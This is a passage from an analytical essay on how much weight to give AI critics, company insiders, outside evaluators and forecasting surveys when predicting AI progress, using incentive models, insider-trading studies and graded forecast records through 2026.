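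They also disagreed about profits, because Habryka counted Nvidia's and Marcus had meant only those of companies that make models. Giving Marcus full credit for both disputed forecasts would raise his score to 5.15. The same seven forecasts can therefore score 46%, 74% or 100%, and most of the difference comes from their wording.

Marcus's predictions for 2026 included that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble. The last is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's record share price in October 2026 and Anthropic's listing in November, although he said valuations might rise before they fell. He also predicted more work on world models and on hybrids of neural networks and rules, which was a safe prediction because he didn't say how much more. To his credit, he said he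 expected a lower score than in 2025.

Marcus has made at least one forecast that will be easier to grade because it has a deadline. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI will manage a list of very demanding tasks by the end of 2027. They include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. By Marcus's account, no system had done more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and perhaps none had done any. Judges will still have to decide what counts as good enough.

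### Grading 2,218 claims with AI

A few dozen predictions are too few to show which subjects Marcus judges best. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (Goldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's Substack posts and compare them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right about most of the claims that the evidence could settle, and that Marcus's best claims were specific and technical.

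Dave Goldblatt gave figures by subject in a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, which frontpage reproduces. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Some of the remaining claims in each group may be too vague or too recent to judge, and a crash after March 2026 could change the verdict on the bubble. Goldblatt also found that Marcus claimed more and more often that deep learning was hitting a wall, while the evidence against that claim grew.

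The grading is weak evidence. Language models judged claims about language models, which is somewhat circular, and no person checked their verdicts. The dataset also doesn't record the sources or reasoning behind each verdict. Goldblatt accepted that the grading was closer to a "structured first draft than a final verdict".

Many of the supported claims are barely predictions. For example, a reader of the dataset found that they included the statement that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. A critic could raise his score by making more remarks like that. A claim that Marcus repeats in ten posts also counts ten times, though it is only one judgement.

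### A business critic's record

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry, mostly makes claims about companies, so his record tests revenue claims more than technical critiques. Luu reviewed that record in 2026 and found that nearly all the predictions that could be scored were wrong.

In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu shows that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini models was so unrealistic that someone should be fired for it, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also made arithmetic errors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet Zitron used to estimate Anthropic's revenue left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice.

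When Zitron made technical claims, he said AI had stopped improving. He argued in 2024 that hallucinations were as rare as they would ever get, and said in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. METR estimates that models' time horizons, a measure of how long a task they can complete, grew several-fold during 2025.

Luu left out one of Zitron's predictions that had technically come true, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Any company that loses money must do one or the other, so the prediction was almost certain to succeed. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasts, shows how such predictions distort a record. It is the average of

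(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Someone who makes ten predictions with near certainty and gets five wrong scores about 0.5, which is terrible. If the same person adds 90 predictions that can't fail, the score improves to about 0.05, though nobody has learned anything.

Luu's sample isn't perfect either. He asked ChatGPT to suggest predictions, then read the posts and dropped predictions that were too vague or obvious. He also warns that his review almost certainly contains errors. But Zitron was extremely confident in several of the predictions he got wrong, and a careful forecaster should almost never be wrong when that confident.

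### Which critiques deserve weight?

AI's failure at a task is, by itself, almost no evidence about when it will succeed. AI fails today both at the tasks it will learn next year and at those it won't learn for another fifty years, so the failure doesn't help distinguish between them (the likelihood ratio is 1).

A weakness is more useful for forecasting if it has survived several generations of models. Suppose each new generation has a 60% chance of fixing any weakness that the current approach can fix. Such a weakness would survive four generations only about 2.6% of the time, while one that the current approach can't fix would always survive, so survival is about 39 times as likely in the second case. The 60% is invented, but the same reasoning is why Marcus's claim about hallucinations deserves more weight than his examples about trophies and cookies. The calculation doesn't account for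 weaknesses that become much rarer without disappearing, or for the possibility that companies will change their approach.

Measurement critiques have also predicted well when people don't extend them beyond what they claim. They give forecasters good reason to expect an AI system to perform worse at work than its test scores suggest, and to look for results from people who have tried using it.

Architecture critiques have the worst record on timing. Marcus and LeCun know a great deal about why neural networks fail, but after what has happened since 2022, there is little reason to trust critics who say the fixes are far off. A critic who names a missing ability, a date and a test that would settle the question deserves to be taken more seriously than one who only says that progress will stall.

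## How much should insiders' claims count?

Critics mostly test models that are already on sale, while laboratory staff have often been using the next ones for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. In November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, reportedly used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many consider the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm this caused. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, Anthropic's staff will have known about this ability before anyone who relied on public tests.

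Insiders also know how much customers use a product and which training runs failed. Companies rarely announce either. Large investors see some of this information before a private funding round. Some of it may leak, which would help explain why bond yields start moving before model releases.

Insiders can test new models months before outsiders can. That lead should count for a lot in a forecast about next spring and much less in one about 2040, because insiders can't test 2040's models yet either.

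However, laboratory employees have financial reasons to predict rapid progress, since they usually own shares and their employers need to keep raising money. Their opinions would lean that way even without these incentives, because people who expect AGI soon are keener to work on it. Suppose 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and they are four times as likely as other researchers to join a leading laboratory. Half of the laboratory's researchers will then expect AGI within ten years before any of them has seen a secret result. Colleagues also influence one another's views, so agreement among a hundred employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their opinions independently.

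The best-known insiders may be more optimistic than other insiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described himself in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* as "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI will improve.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an audience can learn from such statements. Suppose an insider knows what share x of AI research a new model can do, and outsiders consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The outsiders want their estimate to equal x, while the insider wants it to equal x + b, where b measures the insider's incentive to exaggerate.

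Outsiders can't believe an exact figure here, because the insider would add b to the truth, outsiders would learn to subtract it, and the insider would then add more. A vague claim can still be credible. If b is 0.1, the insider can say "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Outsiders then estimate x as the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An insider who knows that x is exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so either word works equally well. Below 0.3 the insider does better with "low", and above 0.3 with "high". But if b is 0.25 or more, the insider prefers "high" whatever the truth is, and outsiders learn nothing.

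People can learn more from a *costly signal*. In Michael Spence's example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can't see which applicants are able. Able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and a unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. Others don't, because it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. Employers can then identify the able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing, because the others would lose by faking ability.

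Insiders' statements about AI can be ranked in a similar way, by what a false one would cost the person or company making it:

| Statement | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|
| Interview | Some embarrassment, often years later |
| Company blog post with figures | Embarrassment, with fixed wording that critics can quote |
| System card (the technical report published with a new model) | The trust of researchers, who can compare it with the model |
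| Prospectus for a share sale | Lawsuits from people who bought the shares |
| Trade with the insider's own money | The money |
| Admission against interest | A loss for the speaker even if it is true |

Some parts of a prospectus deserve more trust than others. American law lets buyers sue over important false statements and omissions, and the company can be liable even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. That is a good reason to believe its past revenue figures. But buyers are more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it listed that never happened, so the company loses little by adding more warnings.

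Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing. Companies commonly disclose many risks, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But risk factors filled about 31% of the main body of Anthropic's draft prospectus, compared with 14% of SpaceX's, based on page counts in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Lawyers' habits probably don't explain the whole gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger.

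*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* also quotes the filing's warning that using AI in Anthropic's own research "may cause" its models to advance faster than its safety work. The warning includes no number or date, so an investor could hardly prove it false.

### What insiders do with their own shares

Directors and senior managers of listed American companies must report their trades, so researchers can check whether insiders profit from what they know. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser did this for trades from 1975 to 1996 in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (2003). Shares that insiders had recently bought beat the return expected for their risk by more than 6% a year, while shares they had sold did no worse than expected.

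*Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) also found that purchases predicted returns and sales didn't, and that the effect came mostly from smaller companies. People sell to buy a house, pay taxes or avoid having all their wealth in one company, but they have few reasons to buy more of their employer's shares unless they expect the price to rise. A sale can be more informative if it breaks a pattern. In *Decoding Inside Information* (2012), Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski set aside insiders who traded in the same month every year, and found that the remaining insiders' trades predicted returns much better.

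Even an insider's share purchase is fairly weak evidence about a single company. If a share's yearly return relative to the market typically varies by about 40 percentage points, an edge of 6 points raises its chance of beating the market from 50% to about 56%.

These results count against the popular view that the rush of AI listings suggests insiders sensed the peak and wanted to cash out. A Los Angeles Times column, *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble*, made this argument months before Anthropic went public. Existing shareholders did plan to sell, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that Anthropic would receive nothing from those sales. But the founders' shares made up less than 3% of the offering, and founders with most of their wealth in one company would want to sell some shares even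 if they expected it to do well.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. An interview is near the bottom of the ranking, and he didn't say whose code he meant.

When the six months were up, most of the world's programmers were still writing much more than 10% of their own code. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That month, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the forecast was wrong on a straightforward reading, even for Anthropic as a whole, though it might be true of some teams.

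Anthropic's later figure supports Greenblatt. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company wrote that Claude produced over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, which is lower than the figure it had given on stage. If the share had passed 90% the previous autumn, Anthropic would probably have given a higher number.

However, Anthropic also said the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast as absurd and expected AI to write 10% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026 was further from the truth than he was. Amodei correctly predicted that the share would rise, though his forecast was at least eight months too early for his own company.

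### Claims about automating research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

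The two claims are compatible. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the pace would rise to only about 1.35 times the original (1/0.74). It would double only if Claude's help also cut the time for the remaining work by about a third. A reader who saw only the 26% figure could easily imagine a much larger effect.

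Staff give still higher numbers. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that it was unclear what this meant. One reading is that the model benefits Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now. By autumn, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though The Indian Express notes that this figure came from informal polls and interviews.

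People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

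Newer tools probably do better. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took 18% less time for some of the original programmers and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no gain. The true gain could be larger, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked how much AI had raised the value of people's work. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake.

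If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their actual gain would be about 8-fold, not 12-fold. That is still far above a doubling, but under the formula both could be true. A 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work that progress depends on, with no change to the rest, makes the whole about twice as fast. Part of the rest is time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a company's figures than from its conclusions. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

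In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. It also concluded that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A reader who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have corrected Anthropic's report in the wrong direction.

Investors like to hear that research is speeding up, but readers of a risk report may respond to the same news by asking the company to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, which would be awkward to admit. Anthropic's understatement may have been an honest mistake. Either way, a forecaster should consider how the intended readers might react, as well as how much a false statement would hurt the company.

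OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had one. The announcement by itself is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI's own figures on human intervention are a better guide to what the system can do than the word "intern". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' *successful* tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. If the agents succeeded at 80% of tasks in that range, to take an invented rate, they finished fewer than 40% unaided.

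### Admissions and departures

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said "We're in a bubble" on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed (The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*). OpenAI was considering its own listing, so this sounds like an admission against interest.

The remark probably did Taylor little harm. He had already said AI was "probably a bubble" at Davos in January, according to ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI 의장 "AI 버블은 필연적"...혼란스러운 경쟁 없인 혁신도 없어*, and investors kept funding OpenAI. In November, he said the most vulnerable companies were those that serve only other AI companies, and individual data centres built on debt. Neither description fits OpenAI or Sierra, the customer-service AI company he runs. He also said there was a shortage of computing power and hoped the industry would keep building, which should make computing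 cheaper for both companies. His remark is modest evidence that other people's companies are overpriced, but no evidence that AI's abilities are disappointing, and he said the industry was delivering real economic value.

A private warning from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, is more informative. Earlier in 2026 she told colleagues that the company might struggle to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*. In public, she and chief executive Sam Altman said they were "totally aligned" on buying as much computing power as possible. She had plenty of reason to reassure investors, but little reason to frighten her colleagues unless she was worried.

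Warnings about danger are harder to classify. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Warnings from employees who leave and give up money are better evidence of sincere concern, because those employees won't profit from regulation that favours the company.

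Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later dropped the policy and he kept them. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

This is the kind of signal Spence described. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have little reason to give up a fortune to make it, so the sacrifice is strong evidence that the person is sincere, though not that they are right. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon held similar views but chose to leave.

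The number of employees matters too. If a company has 3,000 staff and 1% would resign in alarm whatever they saw at work, there could be 30 sincere resignations without any secret evidence behind them. A departing employee who describes a particular test result is much more useful to a forecaster, because others can then ask the company about it.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Some insiders leave and invest based on what they believe. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Weeks later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would need enormous numbers of chips and data centres. By the end of the year he had started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million.

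The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on aktiencheck.de. In July it lost 67%. It had invested about four dollars in shares for every dollar of capital, so a fall of roughly 17% in those shares was enough to cause that loss. Its banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the shares. They rose by at least 20% that day.

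Someone who invested at the start of 2025 still had about 5.5 times their money at the end of September 2026, but someone who joined at the end of June had lost almost two-thirds. Aschenbrenner told investors that being too early is the same as being wrong, and blamed the losses on the borrowing rather than on his view of AI.

The fund then went back into similar companies. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* reports that its end-of-September filing shows a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% by mid-November, so the stake would have shrunk to about $165 million if the fund kept all of it. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* says every holding in the filing had fallen since September. But the filing doesn't reliably show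 the size of the fund's bets, because it reports options at the value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the fund paid, and omits private stakes.

Aschenbrenner's returns are evidence that he foresaw the demand for chips and power before many other investors did. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because ordinary AI products also need data centres, and borrowing magnified his gains and losses. His inside knowledge was also more than two years old by the time of the crash, and he had published his argument.

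His latest forecast is easier to test. He thinks the leading laboratories could together reach annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined figure of roughly $130 billion in the autumn of 2026, so to reach $1 trillion on their own they would need to grow almost eightfold in little more than a year. HeadTopics' *KI-Hedgefonds von Aschenbrenner verliert stark, bleibt aber profitabel* reports that Anthropic is his fund's highest-conviction holding, so he has a large financial interest in other people believing the forecast.

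### Evaluators with access

An outside evaluator can see what insiders see without owning shares in the company. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In Crawford and Sobel's model, its bias, b, should be smaller than a company's, so it can credibly give a number with a margin of error.

In its investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from using AI in research. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for.

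But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. By Kahn's account, METR also couldn't assess how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether a given cut protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

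METR can at least say when a conclusion depends on evidence it couldn't publish, and it has criticised Anthropic before. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* then took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

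Access doesn't solve every measurement problem. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than most real research, and the jump would look too big if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Until evaluators have had similar access to other laboratories, forecasters should use that whole range for Anthropic and be cautious about applying it to the rest of the industry.

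## What do forecasters and expert surveys add?

An AI company's staff and investors gain if people expect rapid progress, and a well-known critic gains if progress disappoints. Forecasters usually have less at stake, and many state a probability and a deadline, so others can check their forecasts later.

### Who makes the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it sends questions to more than 330 computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, and to about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are an elite group; 30 of the 68 economists, for example, come from the top 50 economics institutions.

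LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters. Some earned the title in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. They proved themselves on geopolitical questions, so they may know no more about AI than other well-read people.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which scores users once the outcome is known. Most compete for points and reputation. In a contest that ended in September 2026, the human entrants shared just $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and an AI system came first. It can take years to build a record this way. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. Only 69 had a clear answer when Prieto (2023) analysed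 them four years later.

Traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi use real money to buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Prices are a less reliable guide to distant events. Suppose a contract on AGI within ten years costs 5 cents, and a trader is certain that AGI won't arrive by then. The trader can bet against it by paying 95 cents now to receive $1 in ten years, a return of about 0.5% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a government bond is a better investment, so the price can stay too high.

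AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results, from 2024. These researchers know the field, but they don't have to show skill at forecasting, and they earn nothing for being right.

Sceptics often cite another survey, published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

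That wording gives no deadline and doesn't rule out a new approach succeeding. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 through a discovery about continual learning could have answered "very unlikely". "Current approaches" also meant something different in 2025 than it does now. The survey shows that fergusq's doubts about scaling are common among AI researchers, but not that they expect AGI to be far off.

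### What counts as AGI

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how much wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but their 50% date for machines being able to take over every *occupation* was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

LEAP's latest question, put to panelists between 20 April and 11 May 2026, is more precise. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. It asks whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so respondents have to forecast the panel's opinion as well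 as the technology.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050.

People often quote the 2050 date without the condition attached to it. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, so the overall chance by then is roughly 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if it rises steadily between the published figures. These estimates are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

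| Forecasters | When | What must happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
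| Superforecasters in an earlier tournament | 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2081 |

Definitions don't explain all the differences between the forecasts. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which ought to make AGI easier to reach, yet its experts gave a later date than the researchers who had to consider every task.

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter for a survey about 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for almost the same thing. People who follow such a newsletter are more likely than most to think AGI is near.

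On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers put the chance of AGI in the coming decade at about 0.5%, and fergusq thought it was far below 1%. The median LEAP expert's answers imply a much higher chance, about 20% by 2039. But Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

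They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible when only the median is quoted.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Four concerned AI's results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

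| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four tests, the specialists had given the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this assumes the tests are independent. All four results reflect faster general progress in language models, so the true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single test.

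The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. So their mistake about AI wasn't part of a general habit of underestimating new technology.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

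LEAP's early results also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. At the end of 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

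A reader pointed out that the section contained only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks rests on very few results. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the problems, and earlier models had solved three between them, none more than one. The experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. They were too pessimistic, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how pessimistic they were.

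The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are a better test. In the spring of 2026, the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At the four-month doubling time that Britain's AI Security Institute reported that May, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have assumed that progress would slow. They also gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, but doubling every four months from Mythos's result would reach 8 hours before the end of 2026.

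People who already expected AGI soon did better at predicting benchmark scores. AI Digest's 421 respondents predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 40.7%. They were nearly right about a set of machine-learning problems, too low on cybersecurity, and somewhat too high on *SWE-bench Verified* (they predicted 88%, and the best score was 80.9%). Their worst mistake, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, was predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when it was $30.4 billion.

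The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, but correcting it would still have left many of their forecasts too low. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is more than a third below the actual figure.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their predictions for 2025 than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. So two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

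### Which way did everyone err?

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

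AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous unsolved questions, until about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted something like this, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

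Todd has a reason to like this conclusion, since he had argued for rapid progress, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he also reports his own errors. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, and he had expected the leading laboratories to have annualised revenue of $225 billion at the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth yet.

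*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, wrote it with others. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Todd, drawing on a later update from the same group, puts the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

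In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that speed, it would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028, which would be a small error for such an extreme forecast. The scenario's revenue forecast was also too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

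These results all come from one period in which progress sped up, and anyone who guessed high would have looked good, so they don't show that the most aggressive forecast is always best. In an earlier period, Elon Musk made aggressive forecasts about self-driving cars that turned out to be wrong.

### Ranges that are too narrow

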